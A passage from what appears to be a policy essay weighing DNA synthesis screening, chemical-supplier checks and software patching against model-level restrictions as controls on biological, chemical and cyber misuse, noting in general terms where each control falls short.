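A screening rule applies equally to people who use hosted models, open weights or no AI at all. It also leaves a chemist free to ask a model anything. But someone can avoid screening by dividing an order between suppliers, making DNA on a laboratory machine or starting from a natural sample of a pathogen. New sequences that work like dangerous ones may also not resemble anything on the screening lists.

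DNA screening also does nothing about nerve agents or cyberattacks, which need their own controls. Suppliers of certain chemicals and equipment already have to check their customers, and an inspector can compare the suppliers' stocks with their sales. These checks won't catch the man trying to make a nerve agent if he already has his chemicals and glassware and needs only the missing step, because he has nothing left to buy. For cyberattacks, an inspector can check whether a hospital has installed the patch for a known flaw in its server software. The patch protects the hospital from the extortionist whichever model he uses, but only once somebody has found the flaw and written the patch.
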